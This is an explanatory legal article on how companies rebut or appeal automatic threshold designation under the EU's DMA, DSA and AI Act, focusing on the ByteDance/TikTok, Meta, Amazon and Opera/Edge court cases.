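# Rebuttal and appeal procedures against automatic threshold designation

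## How numerical thresholds designate, and three ways to object

A numerical threshold is a number in a law or treaty that triggers a legal result when it is crossed. Three European Union laws use thresholds to decide which companies, services or AI models are subject to stricter rules. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 covers "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA), also from 2022, deals with illegal content and other harms online and puts its heaviest duties on very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Act of 2024 sets extra duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning roughly those capable enough to do harm on a large scale. The European Commission, the EU's executive, applies all three thresholds. A company that disagrees with the result can contest it before the Commission and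 then in court.

### The vocabulary, in one example

Suppose a city council is worried about warehouse fires, but inspecting every warehouse would take years. It passes a by-law that sets a threshold of 1,000 tonnes of goods. Any warehouse holding more than that counts as a fire hazard unless its owner shows otherwise, and the owner of a hazardous warehouse must install sprinklers. The step from "more than 1,000 tonnes" to "fire hazard" is a presumption, which is a conclusion the law draws from a proven fact. The by-law lets owners disprove the presumption, but some laws do not. The designation is the formal decision the fire office sends an owner to place a warehouse under the sprinkler rule.

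One owner stores 1,200 tonnes of gravel, which doesn't burn. If the owner gives the fire office evidence of this, that is a rebuttal. It accepts that the warehouse crossed the threshold but argues that the presumed conclusion is false. Under this by-law the owner has the burden of proof, meaning the duty to supply the evidence. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. A by-law could require only a reasonable doubt about the hazard, or near certainty that there is none, and some owners would win only under the more lenient standard.

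If the fire office refuses to change its decision, the owner can ask a court for annulment, a judgment that cancels the designation as unlawful. That might take two years. The owner doesn't have to install the sprinklers in the meantime if the challenge has suspensive effect, meaning that the challenged decision does not apply until the court has ruled. Where the law gives no suspensive effect, the owner can still ask for interim measures, temporary court orders that can suspend the decision while the case is pending.

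### Why legislators use numbers

The EU legislature had much the same problem as the city council. Competition law already restrained powerful companies, but only after the event, as the General Court recounted in *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), a case that TikTok's Chinese owner brought against its designation. It also covered only certain kinds of market power, and each case needed a long investigation of complicated facts. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) contrasts ordinary competition cases, where the authority carries the burden of proof, with the DMA, where the burden falls on the company once it has met the thresholds.

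Speed matters more in markets that can "tip." The DMA's preamble, in the text from the Council of the European Union, describes how a platform can get so far ahead of its rivals that they can no longer challenge it, and a regulator who acts after that has little competition left to protect. Shein's designation under the DSA illustrates the pace. The retailer opened its EU marketplace to outside sellers in June 2023 and reported 108 million monthly users in February 2024. The Commission designated it two months later, according to the European Commission's report on *the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). An open-ended inquiry into Shein's effects on society would hardly have finished within ten months of the marketplace opening.

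Numerical thresholds also make the law more predictable, since a company can count its own users before the Commission does. The DMA has an annex on how to count them, which its preamble justifies by the need for legal certainty. Thresholds also reduce the number of issues in dispute. Under the same preamble, the Commission should disregard arguments about how to define the relevant market or about the efficiencies of a company's conduct, both of which can take up years of an ordinary competition case.

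The DMA's numerical thresholds use turnover, user numbers and market value as proxies for a gateway position. According to the preamble, high EU turnover together with many users reflects an ability to make money from those users, and a high market value reflects the potential to do so soon. Both in turn reflect, "in principle", a gateway position. That inference probably holds for most very large platforms, but it can fail for a particular company, and the law then catches someone it was not meant for. Schrepel objects that the DMA reaches the outcomes of competition law with less evidence. The designated company bears the burden of that lower standard.

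There is little evidence on how often thresholds designate the wrong party. The Commission concluded in its 2025 report that the DSA threshold is "well calibrated", citing the speed of designation and the wide range of services among its 25 designations. That is decent evidence that the threshold captures large services quickly. But the report does not estimate how many designated platforms pose no unusual risk, and the Commission was reviewing a threshold that it applies itself.

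A numerical threshold can also miss parties that should be designated. The DMA and the AI Act both let the Commission designate a company or model below the threshold after assessing it on the merits. The DSA does not, so a platform with 40 million users stays outside the strictest tier however dangerous it is.

### The three laws side by side

The DMA's thresholds come from the consolidated text in EUR-Lex's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), and the DSA's from the text published by the Council of the European Union. The AI Act's compute threshold is in the European Commission's *Article 51* and the procedure is in the Commission's *Article 52*, both in the July 2026 version. The DMA lists ten kinds of core platform service, including search engines, social networks, browsers and operating systems. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the unit for counting the computation used to train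 a model.

| Law | Threshold | What the company must report, and when | Time limit for the Commission | Right of rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act, Article 3 | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same core platform service in at least three member states; and at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, in each of the last three financial years | Notify the Commission within two months of meeting the thresholds | 45 working days from receiving complete information | Yes, with the notification: the company may argue that, exceptionally, it does not meet the requirements for a gatekeeper |
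| Digital Services Act, Article 33 | An average of at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU | Publish user numbers every six months | None in Article 33 | None; the company has 10 working days to comment if the Commission relies on anything other than the published figures |
| AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it | None in Article 52 | Yes, with the notification: the company may argue that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk |

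The DSA row has a gap because the DSA uses its threshold differently from the DMA and the AI Act. Under the DMA, having 45 million users is evidence that a service is an "important gateway" through which businesses reach end users. That evidence can mislead, so the DMA allows rebuttal. Similarly, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with compute above the threshold has "high impact capabilities", and the provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Under the DSA, having 45 million users (about a tenth of the EU's population) is itself the test. The preamble explains that a platform reaching so many people can do disproportionate harm, but Article 33 doesn't require showing that a particular platform poses this risk, so even an entirely harmless platform with that many users counts as very large.

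All three laws depend heavily on figures that the companies themselves supply, which would be a weakness if a company could avoid designation by withholding them. The DMA and the DSA expressly prevent this: if a company fails to report, the Commission may designate it based on whatever information it has.

The laws also differ in how much power they give the Commission to change the thresholds. It can update the DMA's counting method, but the preamble bars it from changing that law's thresholds that way. It must adjust the DSA's threshold of 45 million users if the EU's population changes by 5%, to keep it at a tenth of the population. Its power is widest under the AI Act, which requires it to amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for instance as training methods become more efficient.

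### Three objections

A designated company can object in three ways. It can argue that the count is wrong. It can accept the count but argue that it lacks the characteristic the threshold is meant to identify. Or it can argue that the threshold itself is unlawful, for example because the body that set it had no power to do so.

A company can object that **the count is wrong**. This dispute is mostly about definitions, because the total depends on who counts as a user and how duplicates and bots are handled. Under the DSA, someone who only looks at a page counts as an active user, with or without an account. A person who uses both the app and the website should count once where possible, and the company may subtract bots if it can do so without tracking people.

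The choice of where one service ends and another begins also matters, because the user thresholds apply to each service separately. Many people who use Meta's Messenger also use Facebook, and Messenger's user count would be much lower without them. The General Court held in June 2026 that the Commission did not have to exclude these shared users, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (2026). Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the court found the versions of the App Store on different devices to be a single service because they share the purpose of connecting app developers with users.

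**A company can accept the figures but dispute what they show.** Article 3(5) of the DMA provides for this objection, while the DSA has no equivalent. ByteDance first told the Commission that TikTok had not met the user thresholds for three years running, but it dropped that point before the General Court and disputed none of the figures. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, nearly three times the threshold, and ByteDance's market value exceeded €75 billion. ByteDance instead contested what those numbers meant, arguing, for example, that its market value came mainly from its business in China and so was weak evidence of its importance in Europe. The court dismissed the case in July 2024.

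A company can **argue that the threshold itself is unlawful**, as Amazon did against the DSA. Amazon claimed that the provision on very large platforms infringed fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and equality before the law. The General Court disagreed in November 2025. It accepted that the duties interfere with that freedom but found the interference justified, and it held that sorting platforms by number of users was neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23*, 2025).

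The three objections differ in how their success would affect other companies. A company that successfully disputes the count avoids designation until its numbers reach the threshold, and the rule doesn't change. A successful rebuttal doesn't change the rule either, but other companies in a similar position will copy the argument. Amazon challenged the rule itself, and a win would have put every designation under the same provision in doubt. That may be part of why the court gave the legislature so much discretion in setting the threshold.

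### From the Commission to the courts

A company first submits its figures to the Commission and, under the DMA and the AI Act, can submit a rebuttal. If the rebuttal raises serious enough questions, the Commission can open a market investigation under the DMA, a longer inquiry to test the rebuttal. After a designation, the company can bring an action for annulment before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts for such cases.

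The General Court reviews the decision on the facts and the law as they stood on the day the Commission took it. A later fall in user numbers is therefore not a ground for annulment, though it may be a reason to ask the Commission to end the designation. An error that could not have changed the result is not a ground either. In ByteDance's case, the court found that the Commission had made an error of law but upheld the designation for this reason. The court can also annul a decision in part. In the Meta case, it annulled the designation for Marketplace, Facebook's service for buying and selling, but upheld the one for Messenger. The Commission must then address whatever the annulment leaves undecided.

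The losing side has two months and ten days to appeal to the Court of Justice, on points of law only. The Court of Justice can therefore review whether the Commission's method for counting users was lawful. The accuracy of the count is generally a question of fact, so the General Court's decision on it is usually final.

These procedures are slow. The Commission designated Apple, Meta and ByteDance on 5 September 2023. ByteDance got an expedited procedure and a judgment in ten months, while Meta waited until June 2026 and Apple until July 2026. ByteDance then appealed, and the Court of Justice scheduled the hearing for 12 May 2026, according to its notice *Hearing*. On 15 October an Advocate General, a member of the Court who gives the judges non-binding advice, proposed dismissing the appeal, as Schrepel reports. By then, more than three years after the designation, the judges had not yet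 ruled.

### States instead of companies

A tiered AI treaty would apply the same technique to states. It might sort its members by the computing power on their territory, or by the largest model trained there, and give the higher tiers heavier obligations such as reporting, licensing of large training runs or visits from foreign inspectors. A state that crossed a threshold would face reclassification, a move from one tier to another. It might resist because of the expense, the risk that inspectors would see things it wants to keep secret, or the fact that a rival just below the line would not have the same duties. It could also have a good case. An estimate of its computing power based on satellite images might be too high, or the chips might be real but used by a weather service. Objecting to the threshold itself would be harder for a state than for Amazon, since the state agreed to the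 number when it joined, unless a treaty body had changed it since. A state would also have no court to appeal to, as a company in the EU has the General Court, unless the treaty provided one.

A procedure for such disputes, whether for companies or states, can fail in two ways. It can bind a party that should not be bound, as when the Commission designated Marketplace in September 2023 and a court held the designation unlawful only in June 2026. It can also leave a party that should be bound unbound for years, as would have happened with TikTok if ByteDance's duties had not applied until a final judgment. Giving every challenge suspensive effect protects wrongly designated parties, but it also gives all the others a reason to sue and prolong the case. Without suspensive effect, that reason mostly disappears, but a party with a good case must comply until it wins.

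## Rebutting gatekeeper status under the Digital Markets Act

Article 3 of the DMA sets three criteria for a gatekeeper and attaches numerical thresholds to each. The company must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market, provide a core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users, and hold a position that is "entrenched and durable" or likely to become so soon. A company that meets the thresholds is presumed to be a gatekeeper. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was the first to test this presumption in court. The table gives its figures from the judgment of the General Court of the European Union, which withheld some exact amounts as confidential.

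| Requirement | Threshold | ByteDance's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Significant impact on the internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; same service in at least three member states | Turnover below €7.5 billion in 2020, 2021 and 2022; market value above €75 billion; TikTok available in every member state |
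| Important gateway | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year | 125 million end users and more than 10,000 business users in 2022 |
| Entrenched and durable position | The same user numbers in each of the last three financial years | Above both numbers in 2020, 2021 and 2022 |

To rebut gatekeeper status, a company needs to show only that it fails one of the three requirements in the left-hand column, since a gatekeeper must meet them all.

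### From notification to decision

A company files its rebuttal as an annex to its notification. Under the Commission's procedural rules of April 2023, the annex must group the arguments by requirement and explain, for each argument, why the service, as an exception, does not meet that requirement. The Commission has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide.

The Commission can reject the company's arguments outright and designate it if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. If they do, the Commission can open a market investigation. The company still bears the burden of proof in that investigation, and under Article 3(5) the Commission must designate it if it cannot show that it fails one of the requirements for gatekeeper status.

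The Commission can also accept a rebuttal without investigating. Article 3(5) doesn't mention this option, but the Commission used it in 2023 for Samsung's browser, as Alba Ribera Martínez recounts in *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, her Wolters Kluwer commentary on the ByteDance appeal. ByteDance told the General Court that the Commission had set a higher standard for accepting a rebuttal this way in other decisions, requiring arguments to show "clearly and comprehensively" that the company did not meet the requirements.

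According to Ribera Martínez, every company whose rebuttal led to an investigation escaped designation for that service. Microsoft did so for its browser Edge, and Edge's competitor Opera failed to overturn that decision in court, as Stanciuc reported in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* (2026). There have been only a few such cases, and the Commission presumably opened investigations where the rebuttals were already strong. Still, most disputes seem to be decided in the first nine weeks, and ByteDance's case is about how much a company must show by then.

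### What a rebuttal may contain

Under Recital 23 of the DMA's preamble, the Commission should consider only elements that "directly relate to the quantitative criteria" when assessing a rebuttal. These include the company's absolute size, how far its user numbers exceed the thresholds, and for how many years it has met them. ByteDance complained that the Commission had used this recital to dismiss "qualitative" arguments, meaning those without figures. It said that letting a company answer a numerical presumption only with more numbers was a tautology.

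The General Court accepted much of this in July 2024. It held that an argument counts only if it relates directly to one of the three presumptions, whether or not it includes figures. It also held that the recital's list only gives examples. The court based this on the third requirement, for which the list contains only the number of years above the user thresholds. That is nearly the same as the threshold itself, so if companies could use nothing else, none could ever rebut the third presumption, although Article 3(5) allows them to.

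A company still cannot avoid designation with arguments about market definition or efficiencies, such as that it competes in a much larger entertainment market or that its practices save customers money. It also cannot rely on general appeals to the purpose of the law. ByteDance had argued that the DMA was meant to help challengers like TikTok, and that designation would burden it with compliance costs. The court allowed the Commission to disregard these arguments because they did not specifically address any of the three presumptions.

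In Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven*, Ribera Martínez points out that the court wanted evidence of the effects of TikTok's business model but upheld a recital that excludes economics. She doubts that a company could prove such effects without economic analysis, and fears that the Commission will reject that analysis. The recital names only two kinds of economic argument, so there should be room for others. But a company can't be sure in advance how the Commission will classify, say, a study of how hard it is for users to switch to a rival.

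### How convincing the evidence must be

ByteDance argued that "doubts" or prima facie evidence (evidence that would prove a point if left unanswered) should be enough to open an investigation. The General Court disagreed. It concluded from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in Article 3(5) that the arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question.

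That standard is lower than conclusive proof. The Commission's decision had said that ByteDance needed "convincing" evidence, and ByteDance based an argument on that word. The court agreed that requiring a company to refute the presumption "once and for all" would go too far, but found that the Commission had not done so. In the warehouse example, an owner who says that some of the goods might not burn has only raised a doubt. Delivery records for 1,200 tonnes of gravel would probably reach a high degree of plausibility, even before the fire office inspects the building.

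### Why ByteDance's arguments failed

On the first requirement, ByteDance pointed to its low EU turnover. The Commission called this irrelevant, since a company needs to cross only one of the two financial thresholds and ByteDance's market value was high enough. The General Court held that the Commission had made an error of law. Low turnover alone cannot rebut the presumption, because every company would then have to cross both thresholds before the Commission could designate it. But combined with other evidence, it could help show that a company has only a limited presence in the EU and little prospect of earning much more there.

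ByteDance's other evidence was that its market value came mainly from China. The court replied that the threshold counts a company's worldwide value, and that ByteDance could use value created in China to strengthen its position in Europe. ByteDance could have tried to show that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, but it produced no evidence of them, and TikTok's rapid growth in the EU suggested otherwise. This left no other evidence to weigh alongside the low turnover, so the Commission's error could not have changed the result.

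Most of the dispute was about the second requirement, whether TikTok was an important gateway. ByteDance relied heavily on multi-homing, the use of several competing services in parallel. About 82% of TikTok's users also used Instagram and 77% used Facebook, while only 48% of Instagram's users and 38% of Facebook's used TikTok. ByteDance concluded that TikTok did not lock its users in and that businesses could reach them elsewhere.

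The court found these figures weak for several reasons. On every network in ByteDance's own data, more than 65% of users also used two others. If such overlap were enough for a rebuttal, hardly any social network could be a gateway, yet the DMA expressly covers social networks. The court explained the difference between TikTok and its rivals by the fact that Facebook and Instagram were there first, so most people who joined TikTok already had accounts with them. ByteDance had also given no figures on how intensively people used each service, and someone with accounts on three networks can spend nearly all their time on one.

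The court also held that TikTok could be an important gateway even if businesses had alternatives to it. A service can qualify if it is one important channel to its users and a business needs an account there to use it. ByteDance confirmed at the hearing that a business could not reach TikTok's users from an account on another platform.

ByteDance next argued that, unlike Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, it had no ecosystem, meaning a set of connected services that makes it harder for users to leave and for rivals to enter. The court accepted that an ecosystem can be relevant but held that a service can be a gateway without one. ByteDance had also not supported its claim by describing its various services in the EU and how they were connected, which the court thought reasonable to expect from the company that ran them. In any case, TikTok had reached about half the size of Facebook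 and Instagram within a few years, so the lack of an ecosystem had evidently not stopped it from growing.

The court found a second error in the Commission's treatment of advertising revenue. ByteDance had argued that its low advertising revenue suggested TikTok mattered little to businesses. The Commission dismissed this as irrelevant because the DMA treats advertising and social networking as separate services. The court disagreed, since TikTok offers both on one platform and some advertisers also have business accounts there. But businesses can also reach customers on TikTok without paying for advertisements, for example by posting videos or hiring influencers, and ByteDance had no evidence of how much they did so. Its figures on business use covered only businesses that had formally registered, a small part of the total. The Commission had also made this point in its decision, so this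 error, like the first, did not change the outcome.

On the third requirement, ByteDance argued that it was a challenger whose position was far from entrenched. It said Meta's Reels and Alphabet's Shorts had copied TikTok's short videos and were growing fast, and that many users and advertisers had left TikTok. The court replied that an entrenched position need not be unassailable, and that new users and advertisers had more than replaced those who left. It also found competition from Meta and Alphabet to be poor evidence, because both were gatekeepers themselves and the DMA is largely meant to let other companies compete. The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but said this did not prevent it from becoming a gatekeeper later.

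ByteDance's last complaint was that the Commission had assessed its arguments one by one but not together. The court answered that ByteDance had not explained how a combined assessment would have changed the result. According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary, the judgment is unclear on this point. The judgment could mean that at least one argument must be strong enough on its own, that every argument must be, or that the Commission should assess the arguments together. The court's reasoning on turnover supports the last reading, because it allowed that an argument too weak on its own could count in combination with others. The question matters most for a company that has several fairly good arguments but no decisive one.

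### All the evidence at the start

In court, ByteDance calculated that TikTok had only 5–10% of the combined users of nine large platforms, including YouTube, LinkedIn and Reddit. The General Court refused to consider this comparison because ByteDance had not made it in its notification. A similar argument had worked for Microsoft, whose Bing search engine accounted for 3.6% of search activity and whose Edge browser accounted for 5.8% of browser activity.

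The rule applies even to evidence that the Commission already has, if the company submitted it on a different point. ByteDance showed the court a chart of services that had imitated TikTok, to prove that companies other than gatekeepers were competing with it. Some of the data had been in the notification, but in the part about whether TikTok was an important gateway. ByteDance had not used the data there to argue that its position was not entrenched, and the court held the chart inadmissible.

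In competition cases, companies can put new evidence before the General Court. ByteDance cited judgments to that effect, but the court said they did not apply to the DMA, where the Commission must decide quickly and rebuttals face strict requirements. The court made one exception, allowing a company to use new arguments or evidence to contest a point of fact or law in the decision if it had no chance to comment on that point before.

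ByteDance would probably have lost even without the rule. The court also said the size comparison was flawed because it mixed social networks with video platforms such as YouTube, which the DMA puts in a different category. TikTok's position also differed from Microsoft's. TikTok was half the size of its largest rivals, whereas Edge was ten times smaller than Google's Chrome and Bing was 25 times smaller than Google Search.

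### The right to be heard before designation

A company that must file everything at the start has to guess how the Commission will reply. The DMA requires the Commission to send preliminary findings before many kinds of decision, but not before a designation that rejects a rebuttal outright. The General Court held that the company still has a right to be heard under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and general principles of EU law.

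ByteDance had several chances to present its views before the Commission designated it as a gatekeeper on 5 September 2023. It met the Commission at least four times between December 2022 and June 2023 and filed its notification on 3 July. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance replied a week later, and the two sides met again on 17 August.

The Commission's decision stated that ByteDance had an ecosystem, made up of services such as the video editor CapCut, but the Commission had never given ByteDance a chance to respond to this claim. The court found that this infringed ByteDance's right to be heard. Such an infringement leads to annulment only if the company could have defended itself better without it, so that a different decision was at least possible. The court did not annul the designation, because it considered the Commission's other reasons, which had assumed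 in ByteDance's favour that there was no ecosystem, to be sufficient.

The Commission also relied on two online articles for a passage about how much time people spend on TikTok, without specifically asking ByteDance about the point. The court again found that the Commission had other grounds for its conclusion and that hearing ByteDance would not have changed it.

### The appeal and the two tests

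ByteDance appealed in September 2024. The company argues that the General Court used the wrong legal test, made the presumption about its impact on the EU "de facto irrebuttable", and should have annulled the designation for breach of the right to be heard, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 26 September 2024 by Bytedance Ltd* (2024). The Court of Justice's Grand Chamber, which is reserved for more important cases, heard the appeal in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026).

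ByteDance mainly argued that Article 3(5) contains two tests and that the General Court had conflated them. It reads the first paragraph, which concerns arguments that a company "exceptionally" does not meet the requirements, as the test for escaping designation. It reads the third paragraph, which concerns arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, as an easier test for getting an investigation. On its account, the General Court took "exceptionally" from the harder test and applied it to the easier one. As Crofts reported in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status* (2026), the company said it needed only to call its status into question, not disprove it.

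The Commission replied that there is a single test, and its lawyer defended the "high degree of plausibility" standard, according to Courthouse News. The judges asked ByteDance whether its two tests would lead to much the same results.

ByteDance reasonably argues that an investigation makes little sense if a company must win the whole argument before it can have one. Ribera Martínez accepts this in her Wolters Kluwer commentary on the hearing, adding that a company can hardly know how much evidence it needs when it gets only one exchange with the Commission. But the General Court asked for a high degree of plausibility that the presumption is in question, which is less than showing that the company is not a gatekeeper. ByteDance's easier test also includes the word "manifestly", which is already demanding. Ribera Martínez therefore expects that a win for ByteDance would not lower the standard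 by much.

### The Advocate General's opinion

Advocate General Biondi largely sided with the Commission in his opinion of 15 October 2026. As Schrepel reports, he kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard and restated it as requiring a company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". However, he called the word "exceptionally" "unfortunate". He also agreed with the General Court that a company must submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification.

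Biondi's reading favours companies on one point. He concluded that if a rebuttal meets the standard in Article 3(5), the Commission cannot reject it without an investigation. The article provides that the Commission "may" open one, and the Commission had told the judges that this allowed it to investigate but did not require it to. His reading would not help ByteDance, whose arguments he considered too weak, but it would stop the Commission from admitting that a later company's rebuttal is strong and then designating the company without an investigation.

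The opinion covers only part of the appeal. The Court of Justice asked Biondi to address the legal test, the "important gateway" requirement and the Commission's request to replace some of the General Court's reasoning. It did not ask him about other issues, such as ByteDance's market value in China. As of early December 2026, the Court of Justice had not given its judgment.

### Is the standard too strict?

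Schrepel objects that the "high degree of plausibility" standard has no basis in earlier law. He searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase and found it only in the ByteDance judgment itself. The Advocate General's opinion cites twelve judgments, none of them for a rule of competition law. He then compares the DMA with Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty, which forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. The DMA reverses the burden of proof, and he argues that it also does the opposite of Article 102 on three other points. Under Article 102, the company can rebut the case under the ordinary rules of evidence, the Commission must analyse evidence that the conduct could not have shut out competitors, and the company can still produce new evidence in court. He accepts that the legislature designed the DMA this way and does not call it a mistake by the Advocate General.

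The search result is weak evidence of a problem. The DMA's wording was new in 2022 and ByteDance's was the first case about it, so a court had to word the standard in a new way. The comparison with Article 102 is more serious, because the strict rules reinforce one another. A company must meet a high standard with evidence it must choose before reading the Commission's objections, and it mostly cannot add to that evidence later.

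One argument for a strict standard is the need for speed, which the General Court stressed. If doubts were enough to trigger an investigation, almost any large company could raise some, and the Commission's 45-working-day review would lead to an investigation in nearly every case. Companies are also better placed than the Commission to know how people use their services. They should rarely be surprised by designation, since the presumption of an entrenched position applies only after they have exceeded the user thresholds for three years.

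These arguments support a high standard of proof and an early deadline better than they support a total ban on later evidence. The Commission could, for example, give a company a week or two to answer its preliminary views with new evidence and still decide in time. ByteDance replied within a week, but the rule barred it from using the reply to add to its rebuttal. Allowing new evidence at this stage would do little for a company with a weak case, but it would let one that had misjudged the Commission's objections correct its mistake.

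Under Article 4 of the DMA, the Commission may also reconsider a designation at any time if the facts have changed substantially or if it relied on incomplete or incorrect information. Information might count as incomplete if the company failed to file evidence with its notification. But Article 4 does not require the Commission to reconsider, so a company that discovers better evidence after its designation can ask for a review but is not guaranteed one.

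## Rebuttals and challenges that succeeded

The standard of proof for a DMA rebuttal is high, but most companies that have tried one have succeeded. Public records show rebuttals for at least 15 services, and the Commission designated only three of those services.

| Service | Company | Market investigation | Commission's decision | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | ByteDance | No | Designation, September 2023 | General Court upheld it in 2024; appeal pending |
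| Messenger | Meta | No | Designation, September 2023 | General Court upheld it in 2026 |
| Marketplace | Meta | No | Designation, September 2023 | Commission removed it in 2025; General Court annulled it in 2026 |
| Gmail | Alphabet | No | No designation, September 2023 | |
| Outlook.com | Microsoft | No | No designation, September 2023 | |
| Samsung Internet Browser | Samsung | No | No designation, September 2023 | |
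| iMessage | Apple | Yes | No designation, February 2024 | General Court dismissed Apple's actions in 2026 |
| Bing | Microsoft | Yes | No designation, February 2024 | |
| Edge | Microsoft | Yes | No designation, February 2024 | General Court dismissed Opera's action in 2026 |
| Microsoft Advertising | Microsoft | Yes | No designation, February 2024 | |
| X Ads | X | No | No designation, May 2024 | |
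| TikTok Ads | ByteDance | No | No designation, May 2024 | |
| X | X | Yes | No designation, October 2024 | |
| Apple Ads | Apple | No | No designation, February 2026 | |
| Apple Maps | Apple | No | No designation, February 2026 | |

The Commission accepted three rebuttals in September 2023 (Library of Congress, 2023) and closed four market investigations into Microsoft's and Apple's services in February 2024 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft’s and Apple’s services*). Its decisions on the two advertising services are in *Commission designates Booking as a gatekeeper and opens a market investigation* (European Commission, 2024). X was not among the seven gatekeepers listed at the end of 2025 (European Commission, *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*, 2026).

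All five rebuttals that led to a market investigation succeeded, as did seven of the ten that the Commission decided without one. The overall success rate was 80%.

Companies choose which designations to contest, so these figures aren't evidence that the standard is lenient. Microsoft notified Windows, Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising together but filed rebuttals only for the last three. Of the 23 services the Commission supervised at the end of 2025, only TikTok and Messenger appear in the table. Companies seem to have accepted designation for most of their strongest services.

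### How Edge escaped designation

Edge crossed the user thresholds because anyone who opens it once a month counts as a user, however little they use it. The Commission therefore looked at how much people used each browser. In December 2022, Edge had 5.8% of web page views across all devices in Europe, against 59% for Chrome and 22% for Apple's Safari, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing. The Commission accepted that Edge had many users but found its scale of usage "significantly lower" than that of other browsers.

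Edge also trailed Chrome on Windows computers, where it comes pre-installed. Between September 2022 and August 2023, Edge accounted for 20–30% of the time people spent in browsers there, while Chrome had 50–60% and Firefox 10–20%. Microsoft had pinned Edge to the taskbar, offered manufacturers incentives to make it the default, and shown a discouraging message to people who used it to download a rival browser. The Commission concluded that these advantages had not made Edge an important gateway.

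Microsoft also lacked control over Edge's engine, the software that turns a website's code into the page on the screen. Edge uses Blink, which the open-source Chromium project manages. Microsoft had given up its own engine because website owners no longer made sure their sites worked with it, and users were leaving for Chrome and Safari. An engine largely determines a browser's speed and which websites work properly in it, so a company that depends on someone else's engine has less power over the businesses that run those websites.

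The argument about scale seems much stronger than the one about the engine. A browser with 60% of page views would be an important gateway even if it ran on Blink, because businesses would need their websites to work in it. Microsoft's dependence on Blink supported a conclusion that the usage figures already made likely.

### Why a rival could sue

If the Commission wrongly accepts a company's rebuttal, that company has little reason to complain. Opera Norway, which makes a competing browser, instead asked the General Court to annul the decision not to designate Edge. Designation would have required Microsoft to show Edge users on Windows a choice screen, a list of the main browsers from which they pick a default.

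EU law lets a company challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if the decision concerns it directly and individually. The court found that the decision not to designate Edge concerned Opera directly because it took effect without further rules. On individual concern, the court considered whether Opera had taken part in the investigation and how much the decision affected its market position. Opera's usage was close to Edge's in December 2022, so access to Edge's users could have made a large difference. Opera had also appeared on the choice screens for Chrome and Safari in every member state.

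The Commission objected that Opera had answered its questionnaire late and incompletely, and had not argued that businesses depended on Edge to reach users. The judges agreed that the answers were limited but considered them sufficient. The DMA gives third parties no right to take part in an investigation unless the Commission approaches them, so the Commission could not fault Opera for not volunteering more.

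The ruling may help only some rivals. Seven of the 12 successful rebuttals never led to a market investigation, so rivals may have had less opportunity to take part in those cases. A rival that the Commission never contacted would have to persuade the court that this should not count against it.

### Why Opera lost

The court dismissed Opera's case on 2 September 2026. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Opera Norway v Commission* (2024), Opera had challenged the Commission's use of page views, its reasoning about the engine and its treatment of Microsoft's ecosystem, and had argued that these points together were not enough for a rebuttal.

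Opera called the comparison of page views a market-share analysis, which would bring in the market-definition arguments that the DMA excludes. The court disagreed because the Commission had not defined a market, which would have meant deciding which products compete and where. It had compared the scale of services in the same legal category, which the DMA's preamble allows. Opera also wanted the Commission to look at personal computers separately, but the DMA has a single category for browsers on all devices.

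Opera pointed out that the Blink engine is open source and that Microsoft could modify it. The court replied that Microsoft had adopted Blink to make websites display properly and had little reason to undo that. Microsoft can propose changes to Blink, but a Chromium administrator must approve them. Most of Opera's examples of Microsoft's independence involved the software around the engine, such as menus and password storage.

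Opera's best point about the ecosystem was that people with a new Windows computer have to use Edge to download another browser. The court accepted this but observed that Chrome and Firefox had overcome it. Opera also argued that Edge supported Bing, since 70–80% of Bing searches came through Edge. But Bing had only 3–5% of search usage in the EU, so the figure showed that Bing depended on Edge, not that Edge was important to businesses.

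### What the Commission must find out for itself

Opera also argued that the Commission should have examined network effects, switching costs and other factors listed in Article 3(8) of the DMA. The court held that the list belongs to a different procedure, in which the Commission considers designating a company that has not crossed the thresholds. The Commission opened two such investigations in November 2025, into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. When a company has crossed the thresholds, the Commission examines whether the company's rebuttal is good enough.

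The Commission cannot rely only on what the company sends it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires good administration, and the court concluded that the Commission must investigate diligently and impartially, using its own powers. It must consider relevant material that it has or could reasonably have obtained, but it doesn't have to search for everything that might be relevant.

The Commission had met this standard for Edge. It asked competitors about AI features, privacy and password management, and sent separate questions to website owners, developers and other businesses. Fewer than a third of the business users and other participants called Edge important or crucial. Opera identified no specific evidence that the Commission had overlooked, and it had not answered a question inviting further comments.

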